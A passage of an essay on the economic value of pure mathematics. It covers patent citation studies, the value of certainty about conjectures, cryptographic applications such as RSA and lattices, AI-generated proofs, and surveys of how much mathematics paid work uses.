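A patent on a theorem would often expire before anyone found a use for it. *The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, gives some of the best evidence on the distance between research and inventions. Patents must cite the earlier work they build on, whether papers or other patents. Ahmadpoor and Jones followed these citations to connect 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million research papers from 1945 to 2013.

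A paper's distance is the number of citations in the shortest chain from a patent to that paper, so a paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. For example, a patent on airline scheduling might cite a paper on scheduling, which cites a paper on algorithms, which cites a paper proving a theorem about networks. The last paper would then be at distance 3.

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent, typically two to four citation links away, and that 61% of patents connect back to a paper. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that mathematics papers were the least likely of all to be cited directly by a patent, although mathematics had substantial indirect links. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite research papers,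 and patents on things like locks and envelopes were the least likely.

Patent applications came an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly. Indirect links typically took up to 20 years, and Jones concluded that discoveries produce benefits in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". Since mathematics mostly reaches patents indirectly, the more relevant figure is 20 years, which is also how long a patent lasts. Universities and other non-profit institutions produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while companies owned most of the patents. This fits Arrow's argument, because the people who did the research were mostly not the ones with a product to sell.

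These figures could easily exaggerate how useful research is. If ten later papers cite each paper, four steps can lead to as many as 10,000 papers, and a single patent citation among them is enough to make a link. Some citations are also only polite mentions of related work. A link doesn't show that the invention needed the theorem or that the patent earned money.

Citations also miss many uses of mathematics. An engineer who learned a theorem from a textbook has no reason to cite the original paper. Much software has no patent, and trading firms keep their methods secret. The data can't show a delay longer than 70 years, because the papers start in 1945 and the patents end in 2015. Theorems from the nineteenth century don't appear at all, however much people use them.

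The CT scanner is an example of what the data leave out. In 1917 Johann Radon proved that one can reconstruct a picture from its totals along straight lines, which is what a scanner does with X-rays. Hospitals began using scanners in the 1970s, more than 50 years later, and Radon's paper is too old to be in the data. Yet Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had worked out the mathematics in the 1960s without knowing of Radon's result. Counting the scanner as a benefit of the 1917 proof would therefore give Radon too much credit.

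### Users often act before there is a proof

People can use a conjecture without knowing it is true. Software that makes encryption keys, for instance, has to find large prime numbers. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for primes that is certain to work if a stronger version of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Programmers adopted Michael Rabin's variant instead of waiting for a proof, because it makes a series of random checks and needs no unproved hypothesis. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing 40 checks is less than one in a trillion trillion.

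In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test for prime numbers that is fast in theory, is never wrong and depends on no unproved hypothesis. Mathematicians celebrated the theorem, but programmers mostly kept using Rabin's test because it runs much faster.

We can calculate what certainty is worth to a user. Suppose a firm is 99% sure a conjecture is true, plans to rely on it, and will lose $10 million if it is false. The average loss is 1% × $10 million = $100,000, so a firm that judges risks by their average loss should pay at most $100,000 to know the answer in advance. It should pay less if it can protect itself more cheaply, for example by testing the product or keeping a backup.

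More generally, let p be the probability that the conjecture is true, G the gain from relying on it if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. A firm that would otherwise go ahead saves (1 − p) × L on average by learning the answer, and a firm that would otherwise hold back gains p × G. The value of certainty is the smaller of these two amounts. If both G and L are $10 million, it changes with the firm's confidence like this:

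| Probability that the conjecture is true | Most that certainty is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million |
| 90% | $1 million |
| 99% | $100,000 |
| 99.9% | $10,000 |

An answer is worth the most when nobody knows which way it will go, but mathematicians usually have a good idea whether a famous conjecture is true. They cared about the small remaining doubt over the Riemann hypothesis because one counterexample would have undermined every theorem that assumed it. A business can usually accept a small chance of error, as it does with suppliers and the weather, so it would pay very little to remove a doubt that mathematicians may spend decades trying to settle.

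This calculation covers only the answer to a yes-or-no question. A proof may also contain a new method, which may be worth far more than the answer, but a buyer has no good way to estimate the method's value in advance. Arrow thought the value of knowledge in producing more knowledge was especially hard to guess, and that buyers would therefore tend to underestimate it.

### Mathematicians choose problems for depth and beauty

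Few pure mathematicians choose their problems with a buyer in mind. The best-known defence of this attitude is *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), by the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy. He judged mathematics by its beauty and seriousness, not its usefulness. He considered a theorem serious if it was deep and connected important ideas. He wrote that he had "never done anything 'useful'".

Hardy thought that the useful parts of mathematics were mostly elementary and rather dull. One of his examples of a beautiful theorem was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but he remarked that an engineer could be happy knowing only the primes up to a billion. He did think pure mathematics had one practical advantage, because people learn mathematical technique mainly by studying it. Trading firms that hire number theorists seem to value that training. Hardy did not foresee that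 number theory would later be used in encryption.

Choosing problems for their beauty makes any given theorem less likely to be useful, though it may still find a use later. The way people label research strengthens the effect. When a question has an obvious application, engineers and companies take it up, and people start to call the work statistics, computer science or applied mathematics. The work still called pure mathematics is largely work that nobody has found a buyer for. Nelson observes that most modern scientific research, even at universities, is in fields that exist partly to solve practical problems. In two surveys, industrial research managers mostly named fields of that kind as the academic fields that had helped them most.

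Freedom to choose their own problems is also part of what researchers get for their work. Scott Stern tried to measure what it is worth in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He studied biologists who had several job offers as they finished their postdocs, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries between scientists would be misleading, because the best ones can often get both high pay and freedom.

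Suppose, for example, that a strong biologist is offered $90,000 by an employer that lets its researchers publish and $110,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist's only offer is $70,000, without publishing. The strong biologist would have to give up $20,000 for the freedom to publish. Comparing average offers would hide this, because the average is $90,000 both with and without that freedom.

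Stern found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20 to 25% less. The result held when he left out offers from universities, so it wasn't just that universities pay less than companies. It disappeared when he compared offers across different people instead of offers made to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability obscure the effect in comparisons between people.

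The study covers biologists, and the percentage may not be the same for mathematicians. The typical American college teacher of mathematics earns about 40% less than the typical software developer, but that comparison has the flaw Stern was trying to avoid. If mathematicians do accept a discount of 25%, that helps explain why people go on proving theorems and why universities can hire them for less than their skills might earn elsewhere, but it can't explain why a theorem that took years of work sells for almost nothing.

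### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula combines most of these causes:

social value = probability of use × benefit if used × discount factor

private value = social value × appropriable share

Private value here means what the discoverer could expect to collect. The discount factor converts a future benefit into today's money. It equals 1/(1 + r)ᵗ for a benefit t years away at interest rate r. At 5%, a dollar in 40 years is worth about 14 cents now, because 14 cents in the bank would grow to about a dollar by then.

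Take a theorem with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever having a practical use. If it does, the use arrives in 40 years and is worth $1 billion, and the discoverer can keep 1%. The social value is 0.001 × $1 billion × 0.142, or about $142,000. The private value is about $1,400. All these inputs are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Social value | Private value |
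|---|---|---|
| None | $142,000 | $1,420 |
| Chance of use is 1 in 100 | $1.42 million | $14,200 |
| Chance of use is 1 in 100,000 | $1,420 | $14 |
| Benefit is $10 billion | $1.42 million | $14,200 |
| Use comes after 20 years | $377,000 | $3,770 |
| Use comes after 80 years | $20,200 | $202 |
| Interest rate is 2% | $453,000 | $4,530 |
| Interest rate is 10% | $22,100 | $221 |
| Discoverer keeps 10% | $142,000 | $14,200 |

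The chance of use is the weakest number here because nobody has a good estimate of it. Lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 cuts both values by a factor of a thousand. The ratio between the two values depends only on the appropriable share. If that share is 1%, society's gain is 100 times the discoverer's, however likely or distant the use.

A share of 1% is not unusually low. The forum post *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* uses a figure of about 2% for the share of the value they create that innovating firms keep, close to William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate of 2.2% for American business. For a theorem, 1% may be too high, since a patent would have expired 20 years before the use in this example began.

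Companies do plenty of research even though they keep only about 2% of the value it creates, so a low share can't be the whole reason they don't buy theorems. A new industrial product might also be worth $1 billion if it succeeds, but have a 1 in 5 chance of success, reach the market in 5 years and earn its developer 2% of that value. Its private value would be about $3.1 million, roughly 2,200 times the theorem's. The better chance of use accounts for a factor of 200, the shorter wait for about 5.5 and the larger share for only 2. On these numbers, a theorem is a poor investment mainly because it will probably never have a practical use.

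The private value of $1,420 is less than four days' pay for someone earning $100,000 a year. It is also less than the computing cost of each full solution in OpenAI's October release, which was roughly $1,700 to $17,000. A profit-seeking buyer would therefore not pay for this theorem even if a machine proved it, although its social value would be several times the computing cost.

An average also hides how uneven the results are. An investor who paid $142,000 each for 1,000 theorems like this would spend $142 million and could expect 999 of them to produce nothing. The remaining one would be worth $1 billion after 40 years. That is a return of 5% a year on the total spent, but only if the investor could collect the entire benefit. A government could collect more of it than a company could, because it can tax any industry that eventually uses the theorem.

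The benefit in the formula should include only what depends on the proof. If users would act on the unproven conjecture and get 99% of the $1 billion, the proof adds only $10 million. The social value then falls to $1,420 and the private value to $14.

Timing also matters, because somebody else might have proved the theorem a few years later. If an early proof brings the practical use forward from year 45 to year 40, society gains about $31,000, of which the discoverer gets $310. If the application would have arrived in year 40 either way, the early proof adds no practical benefit.

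## Is pure mathematics worth more to society than the market pays?

The main evidence that the market undervalues pure mathematics is that some theorems earned their discoverers nothing but became worth billions generations later. The most famous examples come from number theory, the study of whole numbers. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory and that anyone was unlikely to find one for many years, but a British intelligence agency did in 1973.

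### From Fermat to online payments

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that step. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the best-known version, RSA, at MIT in 1977.

To set up RSA, the recipient picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, here 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 again, and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. But real keys use primes hundreds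 of digits long, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to split their product in a reasonable time.

The recipient always gets the original number back because of a theorem that Euler published in 1763, which extends one that Fermat stated in 1640. RSA came 214 years after Euler's theorem and 337 years after Fermat's. Some of that delay had nothing to do with the mathematics, since RSA is useless without computers.

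Clifford Cocks had found essentially the same method in 1973 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997. His colleague James Ellis had already shown that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but couldn't find a mathematical operation that would make it work. Cocks, who had studied number theory at university, found one within a day of hearing about the problem.

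MIT patented RSA in 1983, two hundred years after Euler's death. RSA Security, the company that grew out of the invention, sold for about $2.1 billion in 2006.

Error-correcting codes have a similar history. In 1830 Évariste Galois described number systems that have only finitely many elements but still allow addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon used these finite fields in 1960 to design codes that recover damaged data. Two points determine a straight line, so someone who receives any two of five points on a line can redraw it and fill in the other three. Reed and Solomon applied the same idea to more complicated curves over finite fields. Compact discs began using their codes in 1982, 152 years after Galois's paper, and QR codes use them today.

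### A few successes can pay for a whole field

We can't estimate the value of an average theorem from these cases, because people write about theorems that found a use and rarely about those that didn't. A fair estimate would require a random sample of theorems, chosen before anyone knew whether they would be useful, and then perhaps two centuries of waiting. The index zbMATH Open lists some five million mathematical publications, so even a hundred famous applications would leave the value of a typical theorem almost unknown.

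However, a field can be worth its cost even if the typical theorem is worth nothing. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on pure mathematics, and each year has a 1 in 20 chance of producing an idea that will be worth $1 trillion 40 years later. At an interest rate of 5%, that future trillion is worth about $142 billion now, so a year of research brings an average benefit of $7.1 billion. The field pays for itself, although it has a 60% chance of going a decade without a success. If the chance each year is 1 in 30 instead, the average benefit falls to $4.7 billion, which is less than the world spends. Nobody has measured how often such successes happen.

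When pure mathematics proves useful, the benefits can be very large compared with research budgets. A study published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018 estimated that the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that scrambles data using a finite field with 256 elements, had produced at least $250 billion in benefits over about 20 years. That would fund the National Science Foundation's spending on mathematics for a thousand years at the rate of the early 2020s. Finite fields deserve only part of the credit, since other ciphers work without them, but even 1% of the benefits would cover ten years of that spending.

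Long delays weaken the argument. At 5% interest, a $1 trillion benefit that arrives after 214 years is worth only about $29 million at the start. At 2% it is worth $14 billion. Anyone who cites Euler's theorem as a reason to fund number theory is therefore relying on a low interest rate, and choosing that rate is partly a moral decision about how much weight to give people not yet born.

### The British estimates

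Supporters of mathematics in Britain often cite much larger numbers. Deloitte's *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2013) put the contribution of mathematical research at £208 billion for 2010. The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British learned body, later estimated £495 billion for 2023, a figure summarised in the London Mathematical Society's *Mathematical sciences contribute £495 billion a year to the UK economy*. The Academy's *Economic contribution of the UK mathematical sciences* gave a revised figure of £489 billion for 2024.

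| Estimate | Year covered | Workers | Share of UK jobs | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2010 | 2.8 million | 10% | £208 billion | £74,000 |
| Academy, first estimate | 2023 | 4.2 million | 13% | £495 billion | £118,000 |
| Academy, revised estimate | 2024 | 5.11 million | 15% | £489 billion | £96,000 |

These estimates measure what people produce in occupations that use mathematics. Deloitte listed the occupations that involve mathematical research or directly use tools derived from it, counted the people in them, and added up their output. The list includes engineers, IT and finance professionals, some doctors, administrators and senior managers. Construction alone accounts for 204,000 jobs and £13 billion. Deloitte acknowledges that using the tools does not usually require a deep understanding of the mathematics behind them.

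So if a structural engineer produces £80,000 of output a year, the method credits all £80,000 to mathematics. Studies of physics and steelmaking could each credit the same £80,000 to their own field. The engineer's calculations may also rely entirely on mathematics that is more than a century old. If every pure mathematician in Britain had stopped work in January 2024, the Academy's figure for that year would hardly have changed.

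The estimates also depend heavily on the method used. The Academy's second estimate counted 22% more workers than its first, but put their output 1% lower. The workforce can't have changed that much in a year, and the Academy says it refined its methods and used newer data. The research council that funds British mathematics commissioned Deloitte's study, and the Academy exists to promote the subject, so both had reason to welcome a high number.

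The Academy does make one claim about a marginal change, that 1% more workers in mathematical occupations could be worth £5 billion. That is almost exactly 1% of £489 billion, as if the new workers would otherwise have produced nothing, when most would have had other jobs. The Academy's percentages imply that workers in all other occupations produce about £72,000 each, or £24,000 less than those in mathematical ones. If 51,100 people moved into mathematical occupations from other jobs and became as productive as their new colleagues, the gain would be about £1.2 billion. This is an estimate of the value of training people to use mathematics, not of proving a new theorem.

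### Mathematics with immediate uses

Cryptography is now a case with almost no delay. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA. Nobody has built one large enough, but an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them once someone has. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues at NIST (2026), identifies the quantum-resistant standards that products and services will need to adopt. The White House estimated in 2024 that switching to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems.

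Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. To break these standards, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given point. This is easy on graph paper but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and encryption faster but also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

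On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes how a quantum computer could exploit the extra structure that some lattices have. NPR reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that three independent researchers had confirmed the attack. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without that structure.

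The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the computation the attack needs grows more slowly than that of older attacks as the lattice problems get larger. But at the sizes people use, it is far slower than the older attacks, which are already too slow to be practical.

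An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Let n be the size of the algebraic pattern, and suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps, while a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2³⁹²⁰ steps |

The new attack is much more efficient than older ones at the larger size but much less efficient at the smaller one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by combining more components. CIRG calculated that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their weakest versions. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make systems in use easier to break.

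CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the change. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident than before in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. This affects many people, since about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM.

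Finding a weakness before a system is in use can be especially valuable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system relied on. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years, and that Claude found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. If a weak new standard forced agencies to repeat a $7.1 billion change of encryption, removing even a 1 in 70,000 chance of that would justify spending $100,000.

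Nobody paid Anthropic for these results, so their price is a poor guide to their value. But the results are weak evidence about the value of pure mathematics in general, because the researchers picked problems that expensive systems already depended on. NIST would probably not have been interested in a random theorem about lattices.

Google has also made money from mathematical search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. A language model suggests changes, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. If that capacity cost $20 billion a year, to pick a round number, the rule would save $140 million a year. AlphaEvolve also made one step in training Google's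 Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

Google owns the data centres, so it keeps nearly all of this benefit without selling or patenting anything. It also didn't need a theorem, because a rule that scores well on Google's jobs is useful even if nobody can prove it is the best. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed. Google published that result for anyone to use and reported no comparable saving from it.

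### Understanding as the product

Some mathematicians think it is a mistake to value mathematics theorem by theorem. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in 2010: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered because trying to prove it had led people to new mathematics, and he doubted that what it states mattered in itself.

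The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports him. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof that wrongly assumed that numbers in certain extended number systems split into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already noticed that this assumption fails and was developing a theory to deal with it. ML-KEM does its arithmetic in number systems from the same family. Nearly 180 years later, mathematics that grew up around Fermat's problem has a practical use, though the theorem itself still has none. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues more generally that some incorrect attempts at proofs have been exceptionally valuable, and that producing correct proofs isn't in itself a contribution to mathematics.

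Thurston had himself proved theorems faster than other people could absorb them. In a 1994 essay, he recalled his early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved so much so quickly that within a few years mathematicians were advising students to stay out of the field, although he thought many interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining how he thought, and many others joined in.

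Something similar may already be happening with AI. Bessis describes how the start-up Math Inc used AI to write a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had already been working on this, and Math Inc built on their work and finished first, with 200,000 lines of code that other mathematicians can't easily reuse. Someone still needs to reorganise the code into general definitions and results, but they will get little credit because it has already gone to Math Inc for finishing first. Bessis thinks that correct proofs nobody can understand add little to mathematics, although he concedes that they may have some value.

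Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two stages the most. Tao considers the last the most valuable, and argues that many applications become possible only once people have fully digested the theory. Cocks's discovery fits this argument well. Euler's theorem had been in textbooks for generations by 1973, so he already knew it when he encountered Ellis's problem.

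If Tao is right, a large batch of proofs is worth much less at first than the same number of proofs that people have studied. Suppose an expert needs two weeks to understand and explain the results on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. That comes to about 15 years of work, or $1.5 million at $100,000 a year. An AI company or a government could easily afford this. The harder problem is that universities and journals mostly reward people for proving something first, so experts have little reason to spend time explaining proofs that already exist.

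The philosopher Toby Ord argues that finding the right question can be at least half the work. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he points out that if a theorem takes 1,000 bits to write down, 999 of them are already in the yes-or-no question and the answer adds only one. But the proof can contain far more than one bit, so this comparison understates the importance of the answer. His other argument is more convincing. There are so many possible statements that even a machine able to settle each one in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by going through them in order, so somebody has to pick out the few that matter.

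Ord values new fields even more than good questions. The ancient Greeks could have invented probability theory, but until the seventeenth century nobody had the concepts needed to ask most questions about chance. Ord thinks the returns from proving theorems in a field start to fall within a few decades, and that opening a new field raises them again. If so, thousands of extra proofs in old fields could be worth less than a single new idea like probability. In August, Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields, partly because there are no good tests of these abilities.

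### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof can be useful before anyone understands it, if people already know why the statement matters. Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on that assumption, even though no human has read the full proof of the hypothesis. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox contain encryption code with computer-checked proofs that it does what it should, which makes users safer even if they never read the proofs.

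The lattice results are a recent example. CIRG and NIST gave their advice within days of publication. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs at that point. Lean had checked the proofs against formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. The people responsible for encryption could still urge others to choose higher security levels without waiting for a full understanding of the method.

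Bessis accepts a version of this argument for applied mathematics. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations that describe plasma, the hot gas inside a fusion reactor, if that brought fusion power sooner, even if people took another century or two to understand the solution. He would not spend the same on the Riemann hypothesis. A power company could use a working reactor design that nobody can explain. Most theorems in pure mathematics have no such customer, and most of their value lies in ideas that someone has to extract from the proof.

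Future AI systems, rather than people, could search a large library of unread proofs for methods and apply them to problems that people care about. This would make proofs produced in bulk more valuable than they look today. The search would be easier if the proofs were well organised. Bessis points out that AI systems can write long Lean proofs only because people spent years building Mathlib, whose general definitions later proofs can reuse.

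## How much mathematics does paid quantitative work need?

Most people who work with numbers use mathematics they learned at school. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by the sociologist Michael Handel, whose interviewers telephoned a random sample of American employees between October 2004 and January 2006. His *What do people do at work?* (2016) reports 2,304 people's answers, weighted to match the national workforce.

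Many earlier surveys asked people to rate how much mathematics their job involved, but a cashier and an engineer can both answer "a lot". Handel asked yes-or-no questions about particular activities, and told people to include anything they did on a calculator or computer. These are the percentages who said yes:

| Used at work | All workers | Managers, professionals and technicians | Skilled trades | Clerical and sales | Service |
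|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mathematics | 94 | 95 | 94 | 97 | 88 |
| Multiplication or division | 78 | 89 | 81 | 82 | 57 |
| Fractions, decimals or percentages | 68 | 82 | 70 | 68 | 40 |
| Anything more advanced | 22 | 35 | 41 | 9 | 4 |
| Simple algebra | 19 | 30 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Geometry or trigonometry | 14 | 20 | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| Statistics | 11 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Complex algebra | 9 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
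| Calculus or other advanced mathematics | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Only 22% of workers used anything beyond fractions and percentages. Skilled tradespeople were slightly more likely to do so than managers and professionals, perhaps because a carpenter cutting a rafter has to get the angle right. The 5% in the bottom row covers everyone from an engineer who occasionally uses calculus to a research mathematician. Handel concluded that two years of ordinary high-school mathematics are enough for most jobs.

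People tend to overstate the demands of their jobs, and the survey probably missed many undocumented immigrants in low-skilled work. Both would make these figures too high. Among factory workers and drivers, who are not in the table, 5% reported using calculus or other advanced mathematics, which seems high but is only about 14 of the 271 interviewed. The figures could also be too low, because people may not recognise the mathematics inside their software.

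A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish daily use from yearly use. Anthony Carnevale and Donna Desrochers found that fewer than 5% of workers make extensive use of second-year algebra, trigonometry, calculus or geometry, according to Education Week (2007). They also found that the people with the best jobs had taken the most mathematics. So employers may value something that goes along with studying mathematics, such as general reasoning or persistence, even when the job rarely requires the mathematics.

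### Newer surveys

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database rates the mathematics in about 900 occupations on a scale from 0 to 7. Counting out a customer's change is an example of level 2, working out the floor area of a new house is level 4, and building a mathematical model to solve an engineering problem is level 6. Engineers routinely build such models, so the scale can't distinguish their work from a proof at the frontier of mathematics. Handel also objects that O*NET's levels don't correspond clearly to stages of education. The ratings are more useful for ranking occupations than for measuring how much mathematics each one needs.

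The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran its latest survey of adult skills in 2023. It asked workers in 31 countries how often they did things such as calculating prices, taking measurements, reading charts and using advanced mathematics or statistics. The OECD's *Which skills are used where* combines the answers into a score from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The average for numeracy was about 2.5, between "less than once a month" and "less than once a week but at least once a month". Numeracy was the least used of the skills in 24 of the 31 countries.

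This score measures how often people use numbers and depends little on how hard the mathematics is. Suppose it averages the answers to four questions, each about how often someone does a different activity. A shop assistant who calculates prices every day and does none of the other activities gets (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2. So does a theorist who uses advanced mathematics every day and does none of the others.

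Questions about other activities are easier to interpret. The UK government's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England* gives these percentages of workers who do each one every day:

| Every day at work | OECD average | England |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading or influencing people | 36 | 47 |
| Negotiating | 26 | 38 |
| Facing a problem that takes at least 30 minutes to solve | 13 | 20 |
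| Programming | 8 | 10 |

The 30 minutes covers only the time needed to think of a solution. Most workers don't face a problem every day that needs even that much thought, and a typical frontier proof needs far more.

Handel's data are now twenty years old, and jobs have changed since. The OECD's *How has skills use changed over time* compares the 2023 survey with one from about a decade earlier and finds that people now use numeracy more often. Most of the increase happened within occupations rather than through people moving into more mathematical jobs. Numeracy use rose by 0.7 points on the five-point scale among craft workers such as plumbers and carpenters, but by only 0.1 among clerks. In England, the share of workers who program every day rose from 4% to 10%. Handel's 22% may therefore be too low for today, although using numeracy more often doesn't necessarily mean using more advanced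 mathematics.

### Mathematical jobs with little social contact

If employers were short of mathematical skill in itself, we would expect jobs that need a lot of it to grow or pay more, whatever else they involve. Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), tested something close to this with American data from 1980 to 2012. He used O*NET to rate each occupation on mathematics and on social skills (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and awareness of other people's reactions), then split the occupations at the midpoint of each scale to form four groups.

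| Type of job | Change in share of US jobs, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| High mathematics, high social skills | +7.2 percentage points |
| Low mathematics, high social skills | +4.6 |
| High mathematics, low social skills | −3.3 |
| Low mathematics, low social skills | −8.5 |

The last figure follows from the other three, since the changes must add up to zero. Jobs heavy in mathematics but light in social skills, including many in science and engineering, became a smaller part of the economy. Real hourly wages in these jobs rose by only about 5.9% over the 32 years, compared with about 26% in jobs that needed both kinds of skill. A shortage of qualified people probably doesn't explain the decline, because employers would have bid up wages more.

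Deming also followed two groups of Americans between the ages of 25 and 33, the first mostly in the late 1980s and early 1990s and the second from 2004 to 2012. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a military aptitude test earned about 20% more in the first group and about 15% more in the second. For a similar difference in sociability, the pay difference rose from 2.0% to 3.7%. The aptitude test still predicted pay much better, though Deming's measure of social skill was crude, because it relied on people's own answers about how outgoing they were. The test covers reading and basic mathematics, so these results can't show how much advanced mathematics adds to pay.

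The study's classification of occupations has a similar limit. "High mathematics" only means above the midpoint, so a job can qualify without any calculus. The decline also didn't last. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) found that the share of Americans working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had grown by more than 50% since 2010, mostly because of software and computing jobs. In 2017, Deming attributed the value of social skills partly to computers being bad at imitating human interaction, but the language models of 2026 are much better at it.

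### Pricing car insurance

An actuary calculates risks for insurers and pension funds, and is near the mathematical end of ordinary paid work. Setting the price of car insurance takes roughly these steps:

| Step | Mathematics | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which drivers and risks to cover | Little or none | Knowledge of the firm |
| Collect and clean records of policies and claims | Arithmetic | Messy data |
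| Estimate the final cost of recent claims | Ratios and percentages | Messy data, knowledge of repair costs and lawsuits |
| Model how costs differ between drivers | University statistics | Messy data, legal limits on what the model may use |
| Test the model on records it hasn't seen | University statistics | Knowledge of how the business has changed |
| Add expenses and profit | Simple algebra | Knowledge of the firm |
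| Agree on the price with managers and sales staff | Percentages | Persuasion |
| Justify the price to a regulator and sign for it | Arithmetic and statistics | Persuasion, legal responsibility |

Suppose a company insured 100,000 cars last year and has paid $20 million in claims so far. Some claims take years to settle, and in the past the final bill has been 1.5 times the amount paid by this stage. The actuary therefore expects a total of $30 million, or $300 per car.

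The next step uses the most advanced mathematics. A standard model multiplies the average cost by a factor for each feature of the driver, such as age or address. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and software then finds the factors that best fit past claims. This uses calculus, but statisticians published the general method in 1972 and anyone can download a program that does it. Suppose young drivers have an estimated 1.8 times as many accidents as average, and each accident costs 1.2 times as much. The expected cost for a young driver is then $300 × 1.8 × 1.2 = $648.

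The company also has fixed costs of $50 per policy and needs 25% of the price for commission, taxes and profit. If the price is P, then P = 648 + 50 + 0.25P, so P is about $931.

The least reliable number here is the 1.5. If the final bill turns out to be 1.6 times the amount paid so far, the right price was $988. The true multiple depends on things like the cost of spare parts and how many injured people go to court, which the actuary can't work out from a theorem. The law also limits how insurers set prices, however good their mathematics is. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2011 that insurers may not charge men and women different prices for the same cover, so actuaries there have to leave sex out of the price even where it predicts claims well.

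Actuaries do have to pass exams in calculus and probability. Handel notes that people may need more advanced skills to learn a job than to do it, and that his survey would miss this. An actuary who didn't understand the model might not notice when the software produced nonsense. But understanding the model still takes far less mathematical ability than proving a new theorem.

### The threshold model

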